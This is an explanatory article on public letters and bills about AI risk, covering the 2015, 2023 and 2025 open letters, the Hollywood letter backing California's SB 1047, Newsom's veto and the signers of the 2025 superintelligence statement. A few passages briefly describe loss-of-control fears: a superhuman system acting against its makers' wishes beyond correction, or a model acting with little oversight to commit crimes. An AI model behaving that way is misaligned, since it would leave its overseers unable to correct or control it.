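# Celebrity and cross-party endorsements of AI safety letters and bills

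## Background: superintelligence, frontier models and AI safety letters before 2024

Since 2024, actors, musicians, royals, broadcasters and politicians from opposing parties have signed public demands for limits on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The best-known is a thirty-word call for a prohibition on developing "superintelligence", published on October 22, 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories included Prince Harry, Duke of Sussex, and Steve Bannon, once chief strategist in Donald Trump's White House. O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, counted Bannon among the surprises on the list. Neither man is an AI expert, and they have few other causes in common. People disagree about whether such lists have widened support for AI safety (the effort to keep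 advanced AI from doing large-scale harm) or made the cause look less serious. Earlier letters relied almost entirely on scientists and technology executives for their credibility.

### Frontier models and superintelligence

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, usually trained with very large amounts of computing power. Computing power is useful for writing rules because a company knows roughly how much a training run will take before it starts, while nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it exists. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) called total computation a good proxy for a model's power and suggested that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold.

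The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* describes superintelligence as AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and adds that many leading AI companies openly aim to build it within the coming decade. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), part of the institute's press material, sets a lower bar of "most cognitive tasks". Companies already sell frontier models, and the frontier moves whenever someone releases a better one. Superintelligence is a goal, and its threshold is fixed by what humans can do. A bill about frontier models therefore binds existing businesses, while a ban on superintelligence would forbid something that companies hope to make.

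People who worry about these systems have two main fears. One is loss of control. Developers train a model on data instead of writing its behavior line by line, so they cannot tell what it will do just by reading its code. A system better than any human at planning and persuasion might act against its makers' wishes in ways they could no longer correct. The other fear is deliberate misuse on a mass scale. The institute's FAQ cites 2022 research showing that a model meant to design medicines could generate novel biochemical weapons.

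The main questions are whether superintelligence is coming soon, or at all, and who gains from announcing it. O'Brien notes that the companies pursuing it sometimes exaggerate what their products can do, which makes the products easier to sell. The institute's staff conceded in 2023 that they might be wrong about how near human-level AI was. Two years later their president, Max Tegmark, told O'Brien that much in AI was "overhyped" but that the field had still moved faster in four years than most people had predicted. Doubts about superintelligence do less to weaken the case for worrying about misuse, because the drug-design model of 2022 was far from superintelligent.

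### What an open letter can do

People who sign an open letter seldom write any of it. In 2023 the institute's staff wrote their letter after consulting a few AI experts and heads of AI nonprofits, and the other signers first heard of it when asked to sign. Signing means agreeing to a finished text, sometimes with reservations, and the staff acknowledged that not all signers fully agreed with them.

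A letter can inform readers about a danger or about expert opinion. It can also press a named person who has a decision to make. In September 2024, for example, more than 125 entertainment figures asked Governor Gavin Newsom of California to sign SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models. That kind of letter has a visible result, because the governor either signs or vetoes the bill.

Or a letter can create common knowledge, and here the result is much harder to see. Take a block of flats where the heating has failed. Every tenant is angry with the landlord, but each one grumbles at home and supposes that the neighbors don't mind, so nobody goes to see him. Gossip helps a little: a woman on the second floor hears that the family above is angry too, though she can't tell whether they know about her. Then someone pins a complaint to the lobby door, and within a week all twelve households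 have signed. Nobody's opinion of the landlord has changed. But all the tenants have read the names and have seen their neighbors stop to read them, so each can count on company when knocking on his door. Common knowledge is the state they have reached: people hold a view, know that others hold it, and know that the others know this. (Game theorists continue the chain without end. Three links will do for a petition.)

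In the preamble to its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* in 2023, the Center for AI Safety wrote that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it hoped to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures shared that concern. The Future of Life Institute used the same phrase in 2025.

An open letter works only if its signatures are real, and the AI letters have had trouble with this. In March 2023 someone shared the Future of Life Institute's letter on social media before its release, and pranksters or opponents added the names of people who had never signed. The institute had to tighten its checks publicly. Two months later the Center for AI Safety confirmed its signers by email or personal contact. It also matters who signs, because a list of computer scientists shows a senator that computer scientists are worried, but not whether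 her voters are.

A letter may also raise an issue's salience, which is how important people consider it relative to other issues, regardless of which side they take. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) cites a poll in which 61 percent of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future. That figure measures opinion, not salience, and someone in the 61 percent may still care far more about rent and medical bills and never cast a vote over AI. By getting AI into the news, a famous signature could in principle make it a higher priority for that person, even if it changed no opponent's mind.

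### The letters of 2015 and 2023

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 with Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others. Elon Musk gave it $10 million for a research program in 2015, and a gift of cryptocurrency in 2021 left it with about $665 million. Its stated aim is to steer powerful technologies toward benefiting life and away from extreme risks. Besides AI, it has worked on nuclear and autonomous weapons.

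*AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced the Future of Life Institute's first AI letter on January 11, 2015. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommended more research on making AI systems "do what we want them to do" and attached a document of suggested projects. It didn't ask anyone to slow down, which made it easy for AI researchers to sign. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook, came first on the list, followed by the president of the field's main scholarly association. Other signers included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three of the best-known researchers in the field, as well as the founders of the AI company DeepMind, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. By the time *AI Magazine* reprinted the letter that winter, nearly 7,000 people had signed. The editor mentioned artists and filmmakers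 among them, but the names the magazine printed belonged overwhelmingly to academics and technologists.

The Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signers called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted labs and independent experts to use it to write shared safety protocols that outsiders would audit. If the labs could not agree on a pause quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Kahn (2023) reported the early total on March 29 in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. By March 31, the institute claimed that more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed, and the total number of signatures later passed 31,000.

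Signers had different reasons. Musk warned of a threat to humanity's survival, while the psychologist Gary Marcus was more concerned about AI-generated propaganda. Musk was quietly founding an AI company while asking others to pause, and none of the major developers did.

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit directed by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, organized the third letter. The center's *About us* page divides its work into research, advocacy and "field-building", which means paying for training, computing power and events for other safety researchers. On May 30, 2023, the center published the letter, a single sentence stating that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

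Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the heads of three leading developers: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. The center's press release described the notable signers by the companies they ran, the textbooks they had written, their prizes and their citation counts. It had no category for entertainers, although the musician Grimes also signed.

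### Suspicion of the executives

The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) pointed out that executives of the major AI companies had not signed the March letter, which demanded much more. That letter would have set their work back six months, whereas the later one-sentence statement, which several of them signed, committed them to nothing in particular. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that the statement did not say what the risks were. The trade site Telecoms.com, in *AI leaders publish desultory public statement addressing ‘risk of extinction’*, found no suggestion in it that pausing the AI race might be one way to reduce them.

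Critics offered several accounts of what the executives were getting in return. Brian Merchant, a columnist at the Los Angeles Times, had argued in March that for a man in Altman's position "apocalyptic doomsaying about the terrifying power of AI serves your marketing strategy". The thought is that a product capable of ending civilization must be worth buying. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz suspected a play for influence over regulation. He observed that the Center for AI Safety did not disclose its funders, and he wondered whether its campaign had something to do with the executives' calls for new rules. Facebook had earlier asked for regulation and then taken a seat at the table where politicians wrote it. AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, later made a broader charge in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*|

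: that talk of a future catastrophe draws attention away from the harm AI products do now.

Some of the evidence for the marketing theory is weak. Kantrowitz was speculating, and the Los Angeles Times reported no evidence for the link he suggested, only that the center had not promptly answered a question about its funding. Altman's conduct in Europe is better evidence. According to DW, he often called for regulation but threatened to pull OpenAI out when the European Union proposed specific rules, then partly backed down. But a person can honestly want regulation and still think a particular draft is bad, and a warning can be true even if it helps sales. The theory also fits some signers poorly. Hinton had left Google that year to speak freely about the dangers, and Bengio was a university professor.

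Even an unproven suspicion can hurt a cause, however. Most people cannot check a claim about how future AI systems will behave, so they judge the person making it instead, and an executive's financial stake gives them an easy reason to discount the warning. A duke or a broadcaster with no AI company to promote is not open to that objection.

The organizers gave other reasons for recruiting such people. O'Brien reports that the Future of Life Institute brought in Bannon and the conservative commentator Glenn Beck to appeal to Trump's political movement. Tegmark said the argument had until then been "the nerds versus the nerds", and he thought that criticism of the AI race had now gone mainstream. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* likewise presents the 2025 statement as building on the center's one-sentence statement of 2023, with a broader group of signers. Tegmark also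 wrote to the heads of all the major American developers again in 2025, though he did not expect them to sign.

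## The Hollywood letter for California's SB 1047

In September 2024, a group of entertainers asked Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047. They had no AI products to advertise, but film and television actors had gone on strike for 118 days the year before, partly over AI. A reader might suspect that they wanted the bill for the same reason they had wanted a better contract. Judging that requires knowing what was in the bill.

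### What the bill required

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047 to prevent catastrophes. The version that both houses passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if its training both took more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps) and cost more than $100 million in computing at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it on further data) became responsible as a developer in its own right only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. According to Variety, no model of the kind the bill addressed existed yet. From 2027 a state agency would reset the computing thresholds every year, but the $100 million floor would stay in the statute and rise only with inflation.

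The developer's duties all concerned "critical harm", which the legislature defined narrowly. The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other comparably serious harms also counted. Harm resulting from information a model provided did not count if an ordinary person could find that information elsewhere.

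Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse and build in the ability to shut it down completely. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol describing how the company would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company had followed the protocol. The company would publish a redacted copy, and the state attorney general could ask for the full one.

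Before releasing a model, the developer had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. The developer made this assessment itself, without needing an official's approval in advance, and was accountable for it afterward.

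The checks would continue after a model's release. An outside auditor would examine the developer's compliance every year from 2026, a senior executive would sign an annual statement, and the company would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. The bill would protect employees who reported violations or dangers from retaliation. Cloud companies would have to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

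The attorney general could sue over a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could be up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model at the threshold, those maximums would be $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages and court orders. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could compare the developer's protocol with those of companies that had built similarly powerful models.

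### The case against it

Meta, Google and OpenAI wrote letters opposing the bill, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator campaigned hard against it. Meta objected mainly to the bill's approach to liability. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, wrote in a letter quoted by Tech Brew (2024) that developers would be liable for harms "they are not best positioned to prevent", because those harms came from how someone else used a model.

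The bill's text partly supports this complaint. If an outsider fine-tuned a covered model below the threshold, the original developer still had to take reasonable care that the altered copy posed no unreasonable risk. This would have been difficult for a company like Meta, which had let the public download its models and could not monitor or recall the copies. Legislators partly addressed the problem by limiting the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control, but a cautious company might still have decided to stop publishing its models.

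Other critics thought California was regulating the wrong thing. Daniel Jeffries, the head of a small AI company, told Fortune (2024) in July that nobody wanted "a small unelected board implementing vague safety standards on a whim", and that a practical law would address particular uses, such as autonomous weapons or cloned voices in phone scams. The European Union's AI Act largely works that way, with stricter rules for riskier uses. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, liked the aim of making developers accountable but not the way Wiener had written the bill. Some of this criticism concerned a draft that legislators later softened. The version Fortune described in July included the phrase "under penalty of perjury", which is not in the final text.

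Opponents' most common argument was economic. CalChamber said the bill would have put California's place as the global hub of AI innovation "at tremendous risk", and several companies hinted that they might leave the state. The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI* (2024) reports Wiener's answer that the law would apply to any covered company doing business in California, wherever it had its offices. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the threats to leave "just theater". His company had objected to earlier drafts, obtained amendments, and then told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

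SB 1047 also had opponents outside the industry. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". She and two other California Democrats in Congress, Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, pointed to work on AI already under way in Washington. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who supported Trump, also opposed the bill.

### How Hollywood joined

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on August 28, 2024, by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate followed the next day by 30 to 9, according to the Wikipedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom had until September 30 to decide. SAG-AFTRA, the union that represents about 160,000 actors and other performers, had not taken part in the debate up to then.

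On September 9, the union's lobbyist, Shane Gusman, wrote to Newsom in support of the bill. He began his letter by saying that people had used AI to make fake pornographic images of union members. He called the bill "a measured first step" toward protecting members and the public. Jeffrey Bennett, the union's general counsel, told Variety that performers had experienced one danger of AI firsthand. He said the bill covered only expensive systems capable of mass harm, and he favored regulating at that level.

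Two women's groups, the National Organization for Women (NOW) and Fund Her, also wrote. NOW, which had around 500,000 members, had previously campaigned against nonconsensual deepfakes. Its president, Christian Nunes, argued that the disasters experts feared would most harm vulnerable groups, including women, and told The Verge that she saw the bill as part of a broader effort to hold large technology companies accountable. Fund Her raises money for progressive women running for office. Its founder compared AI with social media, whose harm to children had proved hard to reverse. The bill's sponsors also counted the parents' group Parents Together as a supporter.

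On September 17, Newsom went to SAG-AFTRA's headquarters in Los Angeles to sign two bills that the union wanted for its members. AB 2602 strengthened performers' protection in contracts over the use of their digital likenesses, Deadline reported, and AB 1836 covered digital replicas of dead performers. The same day, at a Salesforce conference, he expressed concern about SB 1047's "chilling effect" on open-source developers. He asked which AI risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, and said that he could not solve for everything.

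The Hollywood letter appeared a week later, on September 24. Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom* (2024) lists among the signers the directors J.J. Abrams and Ava DuVernay, the producer Shonda Rhimes, the songwriter Diane Warren and the actors Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, Pedro Pascal, Mark Ruffalo and Joseph Gordon-Levitt. They thanked Newsom for the two performers' bills. SB 1047, they wrote, was "not about protecting artists — it's about protecting everyone". As evidence of the danger, they cited a letter from more than 110 current and former employees of leading AI companies, who had warned that the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons and cyberattacks easier. They ended by telling Newsom, "We are your supporters. We voted for you."

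One of the signers seems to have written the letter, which is unusual for an open letter. The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California’s AI safety bill* attributes this to an unnamed person in contact with the celebrities, who also said that many of them had read the whole bill and formed opinions on particular sections. Both claims are weak evidence because they rest on this one source, who is evidently friendly to the signers.

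It is also only partly clear how the signatures were gathered. The letter went out under the name "Artists for Safe AI". Union officers probably gathered many of the signatures, since the signers included SAG-AFTRA's president, Fran Drescher, its chief negotiator, its secretary-treasurer and 12 members of its national board. At least 11 SAG-AFTRA members had already posted messages of support on social media. Meanwhile, the bill's sponsoring organizations were looking for influencers to record short videos, and offered them talking points and draft scripts. So the campaign had professional help, though that doesn't show that professionals wrote the letter.

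Supporters held different views of AI. The comedian Adam Conover, in his video supporting the bill, dismissed much of the talk of a robot uprising as "fluff and BS and marketing." He still wanted Governor Newsom to sign it because he thought the billionaires running the industry were creating real risks and doing too little about them. Sean Astin, who had a master's degree in public administration, sent Newsom a detailed letter of his own, arguing that no other bill dealt with the largest models.

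By September 29, the list had grown to more than 180 artists, according to *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), by the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The sponsors also claimed over 4,000 calls to the governor's office in September and 7,000 signatures on a separate petition.

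### Did the signers have something to gain?

An endorsement is interested if the measure would protect the endorser's own work, income or likeness more than other people's, and disinterested otherwise. This depends on what the measure would do, not on why the endorser cares about it. A man who lost his house to a fire may campaign for fire alarms in schools because of that loss, but he gets nothing from the alarms that other people don't.

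By this test, the Hollywood letter was largely disinterested. SB 1047 gave performers no rights over their voices or faces, no payment for work used in training and no protection against replacement by software. The final text mentions deepfakes only in the opening digest, where the legislature's lawyers summarize earlier law. The bill was aimed at harms such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and a fake nude image of an actress, however cruel, falls far short of that. The abuse Gusman described in his letter for the union was a good reason to regulate AI, but SB 1047 would have done almost nothing about it.

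SAG-AFTRA's other lobbying shows the contrast. According to The Verge, the union was tracking 18 other state and federal AI bills that year, mostly on replicas, deepfakes and copyright, and had never before backed one that did not directly concern its industry. Other Hollywood unions stayed out of the SB 1047 fight, Variety reported. If the bill had promised much to people who work in film, one would expect the writers, who had also gone on strike over AI in 2023, to have joined in. (They may simply have been busy, or nobody may have asked them.)

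The letter's signers were not perfectly disinterested, though few people with opinions on AI are. Performers were already in conflict with AI companies over likenesses and training data, and a law that made those companies answerable to the state could have helped performers later by setting a precedent or weakening an opponent. Nunes openly valued the bill as a step toward holding the industry accountable, and an actor could have thought the same. But this benefit was remote, and screenwriters, illustrators and newspaper publishers would have shared it. It is also hard to see why anyone seeking it would choose a bill on bioweapons and power grids.

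The strike had led the public to see actors' concerns about AI as a labor dispute, and the signers sometimes encouraged the confusion. In *Governor Newsom's Veto on the AI Bill Was a Mistake*, an essay for TIME, Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt say that AI is "currently threatening our livelihoods" before they turn to the larger dangers. It was honest of them to say so, but it gives a hostile reader an excuse to stop reading.

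Some petitions that month mixed the two kinds of support. NAVA (2024), an association of voice actors, posted a letter dated September 19 in which a group of organizations asked Newsom to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013, a bill on training data transparency. Voice actors had an interest in AB 2013 because it could help them learn whether developers had used their recordings. Newsom signed AB 2013 but not SB 1047.

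In November 2026, the British actors' union Equity petitioned the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, for "personality rights", which would give people control over digital copies of their voice, mannerisms, movements and likeness. Global News reported that more than 6,100 people signed, including Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Judi Dench and Stephen Fry. The signatories had a clear interest in the outcome, and complained that unauthorized replicas were already "undermining our livelihoods as performers". Report's *Blanchett, Winslet and McKellen call for action against 'malicious' AI deepfakes* (2026), relaying The Guardian, explains that Equity wanted a personal right to object to a replica and a property right that would let people license their likeness. The property right would be worth most to people whose faces and voices already sell, though anyone might need the right to object.

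Equity's signers also claimed to speak for the public. They asked for rights for "every one of us", mentioned the abuse of women online and warned of harm to democracy. Since both letters use the language of protecting everyone, readers have to look at who would benefit to tell whether the signers stood to gain. A petition is not worse because its signers stand to gain from it. Performers know more about digital replicas than most people do, and the British government, which planned a consultation on the subject, had good reason to listen to them.

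Fry also signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence, which offered him no protection as an actor. He therefore gave one endorsement with a personal stake and one without, about a year apart. So a celebrity's profession doesn't show whether they have a personal stake in what they sign, even if they are an actor.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, five days after the letter appeared. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) does not mention the artists, but it accepts much of what they had said. Newsom objected to the bill's design, but he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted". He disagreed with anyone who thought there was no problem to solve, and accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

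Newsom's main objection was that the bill picked out models by computing power and cost. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". This was the most direct answer in his veto message to the signers' claim about protecting everyone. The bill's text supports his objection, because the state agency could have lowered the computing threshold after 2027 but not the $100 million floor. A dangerous model that cost less would therefore have stayed outside the law.

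Newsom's concern about a false sense of security is weaker as a reason for a veto. A law that covers some dangerous models is normally better than no law, and the legislature could have added the rest later. The concern would justify a veto only if the false sense of security did real damage, for instance by making the public or the legislature less willing to deal with small models, and Newsom gave no evidence that it would.

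Newsom also objected that the bill ignored where a system was used, whether it made critical decisions and whether it handled sensitive data. He said a large model would face strict standards even for the most basic functions. The kind of rules he preferred suit harms that arise in a particular setting, such as a hospital or a bank, but are poorly suited to the artists' concern. Somebody planning a biological attack would not announce a high-risk use, and only the developer can test a general-purpose model before strangers get hold of it. Newsom also contrasted the bill's threshold with an evaluation of a system's actual risks, but the threshold only determined which companies had to do the testing, and what they could release depended on the risk they found.

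Newsom also wanted regulation to be based on empirical study of where AI systems were heading, to keep pace with the technology and to avoid "curtailing the very innovation" that served the public. The worry about innovation reflected a difference in values, and the signers said little about it beyond denying that safeguards would do any harm. The demand for evidence is harder to assess. Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt were wrong to write that Newsom had dismissed the harms as not based in "science and fact", since he used those words to praise his own experts' work on risk. They had a better case when they accused him of waiting and seeing in practice, because nobody can supply a record of catastrophes that have not yet happened. Still, Newsom could fairly reply that researchers can study how models' capabilities are growing before any catastrophe occurs.

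In his veto message, Newsom accepted most of the artists' central claim, that the danger was serious enough to justify binding rules on the largest developers, and none of his reasons rebuts it. He objected to the bill's thresholds, which the artists' letter had not defended against critics. He did not mention the concern about open-source developers that he had emphasized on September 17.

### What the letter did

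The letter did not change Newsom's decision. It may not have had much chance, given how he had spoken at the Salesforce conference. But he had also told the Los Angeles Times that on a bill like this much depended on "who the last person on the call was", which suggests that he had not yet made up his mind.

The letter may have increased the political risk of the veto for Newsom, but nothing in his conduct shows that he was concerned about the artists in particular. He did have reason to value their goodwill. Abrams had given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign, Hamill and Rhimes had backed him against the 2021 recall attempt, and Fonda had fought oil drilling alongside him. The conciliatory tone of his veto message is consistent with worry about a backlash, but the bill had many other supporters he might have wanted to placate. Large majorities in both houses had passed it, the service workers'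 union SEIU supported it, and Fortune (2024) mentions a YouGov poll, taken before the Hollywood letter, in which nearly 80 percent of voters nationally were in favor. When he announced the veto, Newsom said he would work on AI safeguards with leading researchers. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) names one of them, Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047.

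The two bills protecting performers may have made the veto less politically risky. Newsom had signed them at the union's headquarters with its leaders around him, so he could disappoint the same people a few days later and still be the governor who had protected actors. The Verge's anonymous source said that some of the celebrities felt he had "played them" in this way, while others trusted him to sign. Jason George, an actor on the union's board, called himself "a huge Gavin Newsom fan" even as he pressed for SB 1047. A politician has less to fear from supporters like that than from people ready to leave him. Donors who stopped giving or allies who withdrew their support would be evidence that the veto hurt Newsom, but there is only public criticism from a few signers. He signed SB 53, a lighter law on frontier models, in 2025, but many other pressures contributed to that decision.

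The case that the letter brought new people into AI policy is stronger. Performers had been bargaining and lobbying over AI since the strike, but its catastrophic risks were a new subject for them. The Verge called the September endorsements the first organized celebrity effort for AI regulation that went beyond the entertainment industry's direct interests. After the veto, Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt promised to "fight in greater numbers" the next time, and Gordon-Levitt, at least, stayed involved. TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Slams Gavin Newsom as ‘Too Scared’* reports that he attacked the governor again in October 2025, this time for vetoing a bill to protect children from AI chatbots and signing one that he considered full of loopholes.

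The union's direction is less clear. KQED's *Hollywood Actors Take the Fight Against AI to Sacramento* reports that in 2025 the union backed AB 412, a bill that would have made AI developers disclose the copyrighted material they trained on. With that bill, it returned to its members' own interests.

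## The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence: who signed and what they agreed on

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which is thirty words long. Its signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would last at least until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. This is a much larger demand than the one made by the artists who wrote to Newsom. The artists asked one governor to sign a bill that anyone could read, while the statement proposes no bill and addresses no particular official.

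### The text, phrase by phrase

The preamble's definition of superintelligence covers essentially all cognitive tasks. A program that beat every mathematician but could not negotiate a pay rise would not meet it, so the ban would not apply to ordinary chatbots. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), who signed the statement, read the demand narrowly, as saying that nobody should do anything that has a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence.

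"Development" is harder to define. Nobody can tell from a half-trained model whether the finished one will outperform all humans, so a regulator would need an earlier warning sign, such as the amount of computing power used or the results of tests on weaker models. SB 1047 used computing power and cost, and Newsom vetoed it partly because he thought they were a poor guide to danger. The 2025 statement does not specify a warning sign. Mowshowitz's reading doesn't provide one either, since someone would still have to estimate the chance.

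The words "not lifted before" make the two conditions necessary for ending the prohibition, but the signers did not promise that meeting them would be enough. The statement is therefore open both to people who hope superintelligence will be built carefully and to people who never want it to exist.

Somebody would have to decide which scientists count toward a consensus. The people who build frontier models know them best but earn their living from them. Other researchers doubt that superintelligence is coming at all, and may have no opinion on whether it would be safe. The scientists must also agree that development "will be done" safely. If they agreed that a safe method exists but still expected a company in a hurry to skip it, the ban would stay.

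The statement gives no test for "public buy-in", which could mean a poll, a referendum or a vote in a legislature. The public could be the Americans whom the institute polled for the launch, or everyone the technology would affect. Companies could also try to manufacture buy-in. Daniel Kokotajlo, a signer who used to work at OpenAI, recalled hearing there that "we need to sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI about as capable as people). A commenter on Mowshowitz's post had the opposite worry, that the ban would last more or less forever because every technology from fire to cellphones had set off a moral panic. That goes too far, because people bought cellphones in enormous numbers despite any panic.

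The statement also leaves open who would enforce the ban. In Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, says he wanted to stigmatize the race "to the point where the U.S. government just steps in". Tristan Harris, a technology critic who signed, hoped that the leaders of both the United States and China were listening. As evidence that the two countries could cooperate, he said Xi Jinping had asked Joe Biden for an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command systems. The statement endorses neither U.S. action alone, which would bind only American companies, nor a treaty or similar agreement between the two countries.

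### Who signed

Hardin's launch release and the institute's later newsletter identify the best-known signers.

| Group | Prominent signers |
|---|---|
| Computer scientists | Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, winners of the Turing Award; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; Andrew Yao |
| Other scientists | Physics laureates John C. Mather and Frank Wilczek; economics laureate Daron Acemoğlu |
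| Former security officials | Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama; Jon Wolfsthal, formerly of the National Security Council |
| Clergy and religious leaders | Paolo Benanti, the Pope's adviser on AI; the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim |
| Conservative broadcasters | Steve Bannon, host of *War Room*; Glenn Beck, founder of Blaze Media |
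| Democratic officials | Susan Rice, national security adviser to Obama; Joe Crowley, a former congressman from New York |
| Royals | Prince Harry and Meghan, Duke and Duchess of Sussex |
| Actors and musicians | Stephen Fry, Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Natasha Lyonne; will.i.am, Grimes and Kate Bush |
| Business and world politics | Steve Wozniak, co-founder of Apple; Richard Branson, founder of Virgin; Mary Robinson, former president of Ireland |

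The institute announced five Nobel laureates at the launch and claimed eight by the end of the month. Its count is slightly high because it includes Beatrice Fihn, who led the campaign against nuclear weapons that won the 2017 Peace Prize but did not win the prize herself. Mowshowitz also counts Don Beyer, a sitting Democratic congressman from Virginia, among the signers. Beyer's comment, which credits "these leading thinkers" with raising the danger, reads more like praise from someone who did not sign.

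Some signers worked in the industry that the ban would restrict. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, a newsletter from around the end of October, mentions researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The executives it names, Emad Mostaque and Peng Zhang, did not run any of those companies. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who had both signed the one-sentence statement of 2023, did not sign this one. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* notes that the statement's organizers published comments from both men, as well as from Elon Musk, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI. None of the five had signed. It was fair to use their own words against them, though a hasty reader could have mistaken them for supporters.

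The organizers had recruited Bannon and Beck to reach Trump's movement, and they made a selling point of the result. Who, they asked in the newsletter, would have predicted Bannon and Rice on the same open letter? Moore was arguably the more useful recruit. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* describes him as one of Trump's earliest supporters and advisers, and takes his signature as further evidence of concern on the religious right. (Transformer disclosed that the Future of Life Institute gives money to its publisher.)

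The White House was taking the opposite position. Its science director, Michael Kratsios, had recently dismissed the "existential risk" of AI, and a week before the launch Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering". News of the statement still reached the president's supporters through Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organization close to Trump. Its report listed scientists, businessmen and former officials without ridiculing them, though this is not evidence of what its readers thought.

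Journalists and organizers emphasized different people. According to Mowshowitz's list, the first ten names on the statement's site at launch were Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Wozniak, Branson, Bannon, Beck, Rice, Mullen and Crowley, none of them an actor or royal. Castanet, Transformer and Gizmodo all put Harry or Meghan in the headline. Maggie Harrison Dupré, in *Steves Unite*, called the mix of religious, media and technology figures "staggeringly idiosyncratic", while the Center for AI Safety called it the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The center had organized the 2023 statement and had every reason to welcome this one, but no earlier AI letter had a comparable range of public figures.

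### How many people signed

The number of signatories rose so quickly that any count needs a date. The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* reported more than 2,000 on launch day, and by that evening the institute claimed over 15,000. Turning Point USA reported more than 29,000, Mowshowitz counted 32,214 when he wrote his post, and the Center for AI Safety reported over 50,000. Around the end of October, the institute's newsletter said "over 65,000" in its headline and "almost 65,000" in its text.

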